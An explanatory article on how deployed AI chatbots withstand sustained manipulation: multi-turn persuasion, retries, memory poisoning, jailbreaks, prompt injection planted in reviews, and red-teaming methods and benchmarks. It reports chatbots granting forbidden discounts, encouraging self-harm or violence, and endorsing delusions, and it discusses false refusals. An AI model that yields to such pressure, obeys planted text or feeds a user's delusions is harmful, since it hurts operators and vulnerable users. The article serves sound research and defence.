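# Robustness of deployed AI systems under sustained manipulation by users

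## What counts as sustained manipulation of a deployed system

A deployed system is the AI product that users interact with, including the model and its instructions, filters, memory, monitoring and account rules. Sustained manipulation is repeated pressure by users, over many turns, attempts, sessions or accounts, that pushes such a system towards behaviour its operator forbids. The operator is whoever runs the product, which is sometimes the company that built the model and often a business that pays to use the model.

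In a hypothetical case, an online shop rents a language model from a large developer and runs it as a customer-service assistant. The shop's instructions let the assistant answer questions about orders and returns but forbid it to offer discounts. When a customer asks for half off, the assistant declines. Most customers then stop asking, but those who persist can do so in four ways.

### Four kinds of persistence

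The simplest form of sustained manipulation is to keep talking. Each new message is added to the model's context, the text it processes before answering, so by the fortieth turn a request for a discount follows an hour of friendly chat and perhaps a small concession. Something similar seems to have happened at a small UK business. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts a February 2026 social media post in which the business's chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount after about an hour of persuasion. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. According to the owner's account, as relayed by the news site dev.ua, the bot had worked well for more than six months before it made up a code for 25% off and later raised the figure. These details come from one party to a dispute, so they deserve some caution.

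A customer can also close the window and start again. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse the same request hundreds of times and comply once. The customer remembers the earlier failures, but the new conversation contains no record of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, includes a test designed for repeated attempts, which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

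Users can also manipulate an assistant more slowly through its memory, since many assistants now keep notes from one conversation and use them in the next. If the customer mentions on Monday that she is a wholesale partner, the assistant may treat that as an established fact on Thursday. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for the ways in which stored memories distort later answers. The median failure rate was 97% on items where a memory could reinforce the user's own biases, and 53% on items where a memory from one part of life could leak into an unrelated one. The items were built around these two problems, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users run into them, but they do make the wholesale example plausible.

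Finally, one customer can find a wording that works and post it online, so that the next customer needs only one message. The shop then faces everyone's combined efforts, even if no single customer is especially persistent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) includes a draft scale for rating such attacks. Two of the scale's four criteria are how easy a technique is to find and how much skilled prompting and retrying it takes.

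The four can occur in any combination. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps into a harmful whole, spreading them over sessions, accounts and products. A user in crisis, meaning someone whose distress, delusion or fixation puts pressure on the system, may also return every night without intending to attack it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

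A jailbreak is a way of getting past a system's safeguards through prompting. Much of the research concerns weapons and malware, but a retail chatbot can be jailbroken too. In *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, McLaughlin and Holmes report that a "bad actor" got the chatbot on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the start-up whose software powered the chatbot, then apologised to Gap.

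A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In the shop, that would be one wording that unlocks discounts, refunds without a return, and other customers' addresses. Developers worry about these jailbreaks most. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why in the case of cyberattacks. Substantial help takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and an attacker's effort rises steeply if each turn needs a new jailbreak. A reusable technique removes that obstacle.

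In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a product review, telling a shopping assistant to send the customer to a fake payment page. The assistant reads the review when a customer asks which kettle to buy. If it obeys the instruction, the customer is harmed despite having done nothing wrong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the intent of the user.

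In practice, people use these terms less consistently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the operator's instructions and "indirect prompt injection" for text planted by a third party. OpenAI follows the same usage. Under these definitions the discount hunter is a direct injector, but the important fact about her is that she is the user, and the plain term "prompt injection" is clearer when it means text planted by an outsider.

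Memory makes sustained manipulation even harder to define. *MemHarmBench* (2026) studies agents that pick up a planted instruction from a web page or shared record, keep it as a memory, and act on it much later. In its opening example, an agent in a later session produces the expense summary its user asked for but names the wrong company as the recipient. The user sees a finished task and has no reason to look for an attack.

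### The layers of a deployed system

The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* sorts the protections of a hosted model into safeguards in the model, safeguards in the system around it, access controls, and maintenance such as quick repairs. The table breaks these down further and shows which kinds of persistence each layer can normally detect. The table describes a typical arrangement, since products differ.

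| Layer | Many turns | Many fresh attempts | Sessions linked by memory | Many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, while the text stays in context | No | Only what memory brings back | No |
| Operator instructions | No, the text is fixed | No | No | No |
| Safety classifiers | Yes, if they scan the whole conversation | No | Rarely | No |
| Memory | Adds nothing | Only if it keeps notes on failed attempts | Yes | No |
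| Monitoring | Yes | Yes, within an account | Yes | Only if it compares accounts |
| Account bans | Through monitoring | Through monitoring | Through monitoring | One account at a time |

The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and to rank the operator's instructions above the customer's. In use, the model has only its context to work from, which would include an hour of flattery but not the previous day's nine hundred failed attempts. Whether the length of a conversation by itself weakens refusals is a separate, empirical question.

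The shop's no-discount rule is in the operator instructions, or system prompt, which come before the customer's messages. NIST attributes many weaknesses of these applications to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. The rule is one sentence among many, and its share of the text shrinks as the chat grows. Training can help a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of automated attempts to override higher-priority instructions. But the final attack in that family of tests is a single message, so the score gives little evidence of how the model would handle a customer who keeps trying for an hour.

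Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or responses and block those they flag. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs a fast classifier that picks out conversations touching on biological and chemical or cybersecurity risks and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. The two larger models in the family also have classifiers that track the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs. OpenAI built these classifiers for its own list of dangers, so they would not stop a user from talking a shop's AI system into a discount. A shop that wants a filter for its own rules has to add one.

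Memory is mostly a risk for the shop, so *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls over what a system writes to memory, keeps, retrieves and deletes. Memory can also be a safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time, because a request that looks ordinary on its own may look different in light of an earlier conversation. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT‑5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. As of May 2026, the notes covered only those subjects.

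Monitoring uses the record of many conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated detection followed by trained reviewers, who weigh a flagged message against the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Monitoring is the layer best placed to catch fresh attempts and linked sessions, but a pattern across conversations may show up only after the system has given the damaging answer.

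In response to what monitoring finds, OpenAI may watch an account more closely, restrict it, suspend it or ban it. It also tries to close the same person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an intermediate measure, in which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company judges higher-risk. Account-level measures are a particular problem for the shop, because all its customers reach the developer through the shop's own account. OpenAI lets businesses attach a "safety identifier" to their traffic so that it can act against one end user without affecting the rest, but a shop that lets visitors chat without logging in has less information to base an identifier on.

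None of these layers deals well with a technique that has already spread, so the defender has to repair the system. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Adding layers of defense helps less than their number suggests because, as NIST warns, detection systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. NIST also discusses a more pessimistic approach, designing the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce bad output. The UK shop benefited from something similar, perhaps by luck, when its ordering system rejected the invented code and the owner cancelled the order and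 refunded the deposit.

Nearly all of this depends on the developer hosting the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run it without the surrounding layers and retrain it to stop refusing.

### The vocabulary of testing

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its failures. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce forbidden behaviour under a stated budget and scoring rule. A rate from one message per attacker measures something different from a rate from a thousand. The judge, which can be a person, classifier or model, decides what counts as forbidden. This can be unclear, as when the assistant refuses the discount but works out what the order would cost with it. In the automated red-teaming that NIST describes, one model attacks another and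 a judge scores the result, with no human needed to refine the attack.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 shows why it matters whether a rate describes a model alone or a deployed system. The company applied the best universal jailbreak from its automated red-teaming to a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards on, the attack success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after OpenAI added further defences. The 0% applies only to this attack, which guided the added defences. The UK AI Security Institute, working with more inside information than a real attacker would have, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours.

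A system that refuses everything will have a low attack success rate, so evaluations also need to count false refusals separately. A false refusal occurs when the system blocks a legitimate request, such as when a customer asks whether the advertised spring sale covers kettles and the assistant won't discuss prices. Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a range of requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes it more likely that a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers reaches only something harmless.

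### A frozen model under a changing attack

Developers of most deployed models fix the weights before release, and conversations do not alter them. Given exactly the same text, such a model has the same chance of giving each possible answer on the thousandth attempt as on the first. Repeated tries can still make success likely without weakening the model. If a particular message wins a customer a discount one time in a thousand, a thousand independent tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

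Real attempts are rarely so uniform, because conditions change even while the model's weights stay fixed. The context grows within a conversation, and memory changes the starting point of the next one. Attackers also learn from their own failures and from each other. Nasr and colleagues show how much this learning can matter. They designed attacks to suit each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of these defences, though unchanged, then failed more than 90% of the time.

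Some models do change during deployment. Microsoft's chatbot Tay updated itself from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Even when a model's weights stay fixed, the people who run the system can learn from an attack and change the system in response. The shop can rewrite its instructions, and the developer can retrain a classifier or replace the model.

The shop's owner and the operators of much larger systems face three questions. Does the system hold up when users keep pressing it? Does it improve afterwards, and could it even be antifragile, improving because of the attacks? How would anyone know? A good record isn't enough to tell, because the UK shop's chatbot had worked well for more than six months before the customer with an hour to spare manipulated it.

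## Malicious users and users in crisis

A discount hunter and a person in despair may each spend an hour pressing the same chatbot, but they want different things from it. The discount hunter is a mild example of a malicious user, or attacker, who wants help that the operator forbids and uses each refusal to work out what to try next. Attackers can also open new accounts, automate thousands of attempts and borrow wordings that worked for others. The system fails as soon as it gives the forbidden help once, since the attacker can take the answer and leave.

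A user in crisis wants agreement or comfort. They typically have one account, no special tools and a lot of time. An agreeable reply can strengthen the belief or plan behind their next message. The system fails if it validates a delusion, gives unsafe advice or overlooks a danger to life, even if it produces no forbidden content. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which each reply looks supportive but the replies together feed the user's illness. For example, warm validation may reinforce the unusual beliefs of someone prone to psychosis.

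OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, with some people counted in more than one group. By the time of OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the share had held, 0.15% of them would be about 1.35 million people a week. These figures are rough, and OpenAI warned that small changes in method can change its estimates a lot.

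### The identification problem

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. The question could come from a parent who has found a toddler with an open bottle, from someone thinking about suicide, from someone who wants to poison a relative, or from a nurse. The difficulty follows from three premises:

1. The system has the user's words and perhaps some history, but no direct access to the user's purpose.
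2. People with different purposes can send the same words.
3. The right reply depends on the purpose.

A rule based on a single message will therefore treat all four people alike, and some of them wrongly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user is an attacker rather than a frightened parent, after a message, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times likelier an attacker is to write that message. If both are equally likely to write it, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change.

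The third premise is the weakest. A reply that gives the number of a poison helpline and urges an immediate call serves both the parent and the suicidal person, and does little for the poisoner. When such a reply exists, the system does not need to know who is asking. But this reply fails the nurse, who needs the actual figure. Further messages help the system tell these people apart only to the extent that they write different things, and an attacker can pose as someone in distress.

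### Inferring intent over several turns

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, call the problem "unsolvable from a single turn of dialogue" and propose that the system infer intent as the conversation goes on. They model the conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard framework for choices made in sequence. The state *s* is the whole conversation so far, the action *a* is the system's next reply, and the user's answer produces the next state. The user's intent is a hidden variable *z*, written out as a short description of what the user is after. The system's choice of reply then has two parts:

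π(a | s) = Σ_z π_R(a | s, z) · π_I(z | s)

Here π_I is the probability of each intent given the conversation, and π_R is the probability of each reply given the conversation and that intent.

The system cannot sum over every possible description of a user's intent, so it samples. At each turn, a language model writes five guesses about what the user wants. A small add-on, the critic, scores each guess by how well the rest of the conversation should go if the system acts on it, and the system picks one at random, favouring high scores. The model then drafts several replies that fit the chosen guess, and another critic helps pick one. Because training changes only the critics, they can also steer a model that another company hosts.

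The critics learn from a reward that gives one point for a safe reply and one for helping a benign user. Safely helping a benign user earns 2, refusing anyone earns 1, and giving an attacker harmful help earns 0. The "robust" version adds a penalty for guesses whose reward is far above that of the worst guess on the list. The penalty is meant to discourage the system from relying on a reading that gives a good result only if the user is benign.

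Belaire and colleagues prove that sampling by critic score never lowers the expected score, no matter how few guesses the model writes. The proof covers only the critic's own scores, so it offers no protection if the critic misjudges people.

The tests used conversations built from existing collections of single prompts, with a language model playing a user who works gradually towards the original request. The table gives results on WildJailbreak, a collection of benign requests and harmful ones, some of which are disguised. Zephyr-7B is a small open model.

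| System | Attackers refused | Benign users helped |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, standard critics | 60.5% | 99.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, robust critics | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 48.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, robust critics | 71.3% | 98.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.4-mini is large, and longer reasoning alone does not explain it, since the model refused only 50.8% of attackers with reasoning switched on and no critics. More than a quarter of the simulated attackers still beat the best system in the table.

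A bigger limitation is that every simulated user was either adversarial or benign. The reward therefore doesn't cover someone who wants a chatbot to agree that the neighbours are reading her thoughts. She isn't asking for forbidden information, but agreeing with her would serve her badly.

### The risk of misreading innocent people

A system that infers users' intent will sometimes guess wrong. With Zephyr-7B, one benign user in ten got no help under the robust critics, compared with one in a hundred under the standard critics. With GPT-5.4-mini, the robust critics caused no such loss on WildJailbreak and a loss of about three percentage points on a medical collection, so the size of the loss seems to depend on the underlying model.

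Because few users are in crisis, even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly people who are not. If 0.15% of a million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI's figure suggests, that is 1,500 people. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would correctly flag 1,350 users and wrongly flag 9,985. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases.

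*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but the two researchers who read all of them confirmed only 82. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts. These people were already known to be in trouble, so if the same tool were used on ordinary users, a larger share of its flags would probably be false alarms.

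How much an error matters depends on what the system does next. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which does little harm to a wrongly flagged user. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a more severe response, in which human reviewers can ban accounts and refer imminent threats against others to the police. At that time the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

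The objection is therefore strong when a guess leads to a refusal, ban or police referral, and much weaker when it leads to a more careful tone or a helpline number. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that users in ordinary chats had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without its safety summaries, though the test was internal. Declining to infer anything about users also has drawbacks, because the system then makes the same assumption about everyone.

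### Long conversations and real chat logs

In the August 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

The statement included no figures for how much the safeguards weaken as a conversation grows. In October, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it reported that further work had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it did not give the starting rates. All of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

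Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of whom came from a support group. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, now an old model. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

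The chatbots did worse when users expressed violent thoughts. The paper is inconsistent about how often they encouraged violence, giving the share of cases as 17% in one place and a third in others. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards.

These people took part because something had gone wrong, so their percentages are a poor guide to ChatGPT's users in general. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but the logs don't establish that the message was the cause. People who were going to talk for hours anyway may also have been more likely to express romantic interest.

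*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models do better by replaying 589 conversation excerpts from 18 such users to other models. Each model received the real conversation up to a given user message and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 15.6% of the relevant replies, compared with 86.2% for the original chatbots.

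Part of that gap comes from selection, since the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original responses, but its rate fell to 50.3% when it was rerun. The rate of failing to discourage self-harm also depended on the length of the history, rising from 30.0% to 41.1% when 350 more of the earlier messages were included.

Plaintiffs have made a stronger claim in court than this research does. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. A court has since coordinated a number of such cases into one California proceeding, and OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement while the facts emerge.

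The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT intensified delusions and suicidal thinking. The chat logs show what chatbots wrote to people who came to harm. The logs are consistent with the allegation but don't prove it, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared without a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an agreeable chatbot can lead even an ideally rational user into delusion. The model makes this mechanism more plausible but can't show whether it operated in a particular case.

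### Tests with simulated patients

Researchers can't ethically push real people in crisis to see when a chatbot fails, so they have language models play them. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) divides such a test into three steps. A model plays a user from a profile developed with clinical guidance, a judge scores the conversation, and the scores combine into a rating of the chatbot.

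*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that clinicians found VERA-MH's simulated users mostly showed the intended level of suicide risk but less reliably matched the intended style of disclosure. This is a significant weakness because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts are among the hardest to identify.

Weilnhammer and colleagues created 30 simulated users by combining each of five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with each of six aims, such as getting a belief validated or getting help with a risky action. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Concerning behaviour by the chatbots rose as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users prone to mania or psychosis. The chatbots showed significantly less of it with simulated users without a mental illness.

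The researchers also replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, and its later replies stayed safer for the five turns they checked. The automated judge's ratings correlated only moderately with those of 27 clinicians (0.49), but the clinicians agreed with each other even less (0.41).

However, the model playing the patient had instructions to provoke a failure. It wrote as a patient would but used feedback as an attacker would. The results are therefore better evidence of how badly a chatbot can treat a patient than of how it usually treats one.

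*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested deployed products through their public interfaces, using 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The simulated users were either thinking about suicide or actively planning it. The researchers counted harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs, and called a conversation "high-intensity" if it contained five or more instances. Claude Sonnet 5 reached that level in 10.0% of its conversations and GPT-5.5 in 16.7%, compared with 76.7% for the companion app Replika and 82.5% for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.4, from the same company as GPT-5.5, scored the conversations, and the researchers had not yet repeated the scoring with another company's model.

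Grok recognised the crisis in 85.0% of its conversations. A system can evidently detect that a user is in danger and still respond badly, so inferring intent better would solve only part of the problem.

### A manipulation scenario and trough duration

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested complaints that OpenAI's newer models had lost the empathy of GPT-4o. They ran 14 scenarios of ten turns, five times each, on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They wrote every user message in advance instead of letting a model improvise. The scripts move from disclosure (turns 1–3) through requests for advice (4–5) and growing attachment (6–7) to a resolution (8–10).

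An automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Empathy scores barely differed between the models. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on crisis detection (9.20 versus 8.41) but lower on advice safety (9.28 versus 9.70). The first author's company makes the judge, and the study had no human ratings to compare it with.

In one scenario, a manipulative user applies guilt and emotional pressure to get unsafe medical advice. All three models' scores for advice safety collapse at turn 2. GPT-4o then swings between unsafe and safe replies. o4-mini scores between 3 and 4 from turn 4 to turn 7 and recovers only when the scripted pressure eases. GPT-5-mini falls about as low but recovers faster. In turns 1 to 6, GPT-4o keeps a perfect score for maintaining appropriate boundaries as an AI, even as its medical advice becomes less safe. The other two models drop to 8 on that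 measure during turns 6 and 7.

Most of this is not visible in the average advice-safety scores, which were 7.58 for GPT-4o, 6.46 for GPT-5-mini and 5.84 for o4-mini. Keeman and Keeman therefore propose measuring trough duration, the number of consecutive turns in which the advice stays unsafe, with a score of 5 as the threshold. If two chatbots each gave four unsafe replies in ten turns, one consecutively and the other with safe replies between them, their averages could be identical, but their trough durations would be 4 and 1. For someone deciding whether to stop taking a medication, four unsafe replies in a row are plausibly more dangerous, because no better advice comes between them.

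The measure needs firmer rules before anyone relies on it. The paper's text gives the length of o4-mini's trough as five turns but places it at turns 4 to 7, which is four turns, and a figure caption gives the length as seven. Averaging several runs before looking for the trough can also produce a longer dip than any in a single run. Because the script continues regardless of the replies, it can't show whether a real person would have left, argued or followed the advice.

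Trough duration is also much less useful for measuring attacks, because an attacker may need only one unsafe answer. Belaire and colleagues end each simulated attack at the first harmful reply.

### Whether one score can cover both groups

The simplest robustness score counts refusals. Refusal is the right response to an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon, but a person who confides suicidal thoughts and is flatly refused loses a chance to talk. Moore and colleagues, in the chat-log study, cite clinical research suggesting that talking about such thoughts can help. None of these tests followed a real person after a refusal, so the size of that harm is unknown. A system should withhold instructions for suicide or violence from both groups, and the same safety classifier can help with both.

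A better metric would count how often the system gives the right reply for the particular user. OpenAI does something similar within its mental-health categories, where it measures compliance with desired behaviour. But someone has to define the right reply for each kind of user, and the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

Combining the groups also requires weighting them, and a gain on one measure can then hide a failure on another. In *DelusionEval*, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic of the models tested, at 9.9%, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

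Model comparisons using Keeman and Keeman's composite score depend heavily on how its components are weighted. The score rises from 9.07 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that is not statistically significant. Crisis detection counts for 30% of the composite and advice safety for 20%. If those two weights were swapped, the rise would shrink to almost zero. Reporting separate figures for attackers, users in crisis and ordinary users would at least prevent a gain for one group from hiding a loss for another.

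## How testers put a system under pressure

The measured failure rate depends heavily on who or what plays the user in the test. This can be a fixed script, a skilled tester, a crowd of volunteers, another language model, or the people who would use the product anyway. Only some of these can react when the system refuses, which matters a great deal when testing how it handles persistent users.

### Scripted dialogues

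A scripted test puts the same prepared conversations to every model. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,053 of them in Chinese and English, each three to ten turns long. A human annotator chose a topic, a type of harm and one of seven general styles of attack, then wrote an opening message. One of three chatbots answered, and the annotator wrote the next message in response. They continued until the dialogue was long enough or the chatbot had clearly given in or held firm. Experts then reviewed every dialogue twice.

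The annotators could therefore react to refusals, but the later models were tested on recordings of those conversations. At each turn, the tested model receives the conversation so far, including the original chatbot's replies, and writes the next reply. A judge scores the reply from 1 to 10 on recognising the risk, handling it and staying consistent. The lowest-scoring turn sets the score for the dialogue, and a score below 7 counts as a successful attack. Cao (2026), a set of slides on the benchmark, reports attack success rates between 52% and 70% for most of the 19 models, all of which are now old. Nearly all the models' average scores are between 6.6 and 8.3, so a slightly different cut-off would probably change those rates a lot.

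Replaying a recorded conversation can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose the recorded shop assistant offers 5% off in turn 2, and the customer asks for double that in turn 3. A model that would never have offered the 5% now has that offer in its history and may go along with it, which makes it look weaker. If the model refuses instead, turn 4 is still the customer's recorded reply to a different answer. A real customer would have responded to the refusal by trying something else, so the model may look stronger. DelusionEval, which replays real chat logs, has the same limitation.

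*MultiBreak* is larger and relies on language models for most of the writing. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from 2,201 attack dialogues and 3,010 harmful aims in older collections. They trained models to turn an aim into a series of user messages, tried these messages on five target models, and had automated judges decide which attacks worked. They kept the reliable successes, sent the borderline cases to another model for rewriting and discarded the rest. Then they retrained the writing models on the successes and repeated the process. The finished set has 10,389 dialogues of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct aims.

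Success rates are high partly because the researchers kept the dialogues that worked. On GPT-4.1-mini, 74.8% of the dialogues succeeded on the first try and 88.4% within ten tries, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard. These figures measure how hard this set of dialogues is to withstand, and an ordinary attacker's success rate could be quite different. The rates also depend on the judge. For a small DeepSeek model, one judge put the first-try rate at 83.3% and another put it at 26.6%.

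Song and colleagues acknowledge that their messages are written in advance, and they checked that the dialogues are coherent from turn to turn. But that check doesn't help once the target departs from the script. If the shop's assistant refuses a discount in turn 2, the customer may still thank it for the discount in turn 3.

Scripted tests are easy to rerun and identical for every model, so they are useful for comparing models or checking whether an update has broken something. They also become outdated. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues argue in *Gandalf the Red* (2025) that many attacks in public benchmarks are easy for model providers to block, which makes the results too optimistic.

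### Expert testers

Before an expert tests a system, the operator decides which behaviour counts as a failure and whether the tester gets only the public product or also details of its defences. The tester then talks to the system, reads each refusal, and decides whether to press on, change approach or start again, which a script can't do. When an attack works, the operator receives the transcript and tries to reproduce the failure and repair it. Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

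The older datasets that Song and colleagues used for comparison give some evidence of what skilled people add. One of these, MHJ, consists of 537 dialogues by human red-teamers, some as long as 34 turns. With Llama Guard as the judge, 40.2% of them succeeded on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, compared with at most 7.8% for three older datasets that relied on templates or language models. With a second judge, the gap was much smaller, at 70.1% to 63.9%. The MHJ dialogues were recorded, so the red-teamers never saw GPT-4.1-mini's answers, and they would presumably have done better attacking it live.

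Expert time is expensive, which is why MHJ has only 537 dialogues while *MultiBreak* has more than 10,000. A small team also tends to look for the kinds of weakness it already knows about. Experts are good at showing that a failure exists but much worse at estimating how often it would occur.

### Competitions and games

Testers can use a game to recruit far more attackers than they could pay. Lakera, an AI security company, has run an online game called Gandalf since May 2023. Players try to get a language model to reveal a secret password, and each success unlocks another level with a different defence. By the time of the 2025 study, more than a million players had sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

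Pfister and colleagues ran a special version of the game for the study from 1 October to 7 November 2024. They randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models, all now old, and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot restricted to certain topics. They also randomised the order of the middle levels. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in 36,286 sessions, counting all of one player's attempts at a level as one session.

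Players won by obtaining a password, so there was little need for a judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The final level combined three defences: a filter for telltale words, a second model that looked for malicious behaviour, and stricter instructions. Everyone who reached it had already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them, depending on the application, beat all three together.

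Pfister and colleagues score a defence on ordinary users as well as attackers. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attackers' sessions in which no attempt succeeds. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The combined score is

V = (1 − λ) · AFR + λ · SCR

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary users count. Scoring whole sessions takes persistence seriously: an attacker who fails forty-nine times and succeeds on the fiftieth has won, and one false refusal is enough to spoil a user's session.

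Suppose a strict defence stops 90% of attackers and leaves 70% of ordinary sessions untouched, while a lenient one stops 75% and leaves 95% untouched. If λ, the weight given to untouched sessions, is 0.5, the lenient defence scores higher, 0.85 to 0.80. If λ is 0.1, the strict one scores higher, 0.88 to 0.77. A bank and a recipe website could reasonably choose different values of λ.

The part of the score for ordinary users is harder to measure, because a game about stealing passwords has no ordinary users. The researchers substituted 1,000 general chat prompts and, separately, 60 harmless prompts written to trigger the defences. For most defences, the completion rate (SCR) depended heavily on which set they used. They also found that strict instructions made answers shorter and changed their content without blocking anything, a drawback that SCR does not measure.

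Recording whole sessions let the researchers study a defence that responds to repeated attempts. In a simulation with the combined defence, closing a session after three flagged messages stopped 75% of the attacks that no single defence had caught on its own, but it also interrupted more ordinary users.

Gandalf's main weakness as a test is that players have only one goal, to get a password out of a model. This is quick, harmless and easy to verify, whereas much sustained manipulation is none of these. For example, no player spends a week persuading an assistant that she is a wholesale partner. Players also choose when to give up, so a defence may do well partly because they find its level tedious.

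### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is a language model, or a program built around one, that takes the place of the human tester. The basic loop is simple:

1. The tester gives the attacker a goal, such as getting a discount from the shop's assistant.
2. The attacker writes a message, and the target replies.
3. A judge compares the reply with the goal and decides whether the target has failed.
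4. If it hasn't, the attacker receives the reply, and often the judge's score, and writes another message or starts a new conversation.

The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the budget runs out. Tests with simulated patients work in much the same way, but use a patient's profile instead of the attacker's goal.

The tester sets the attacker's budget in advance, and its size can affect the result as much as the target does. A test limited to ten turns will miss a failure that would have come at turn fifteen. The tester also decides how many times the attacker may start again. Ten turns and twenty fresh starts allow 200 messages per goal, so the resulting success rate isn't comparable with one from a single conversation.

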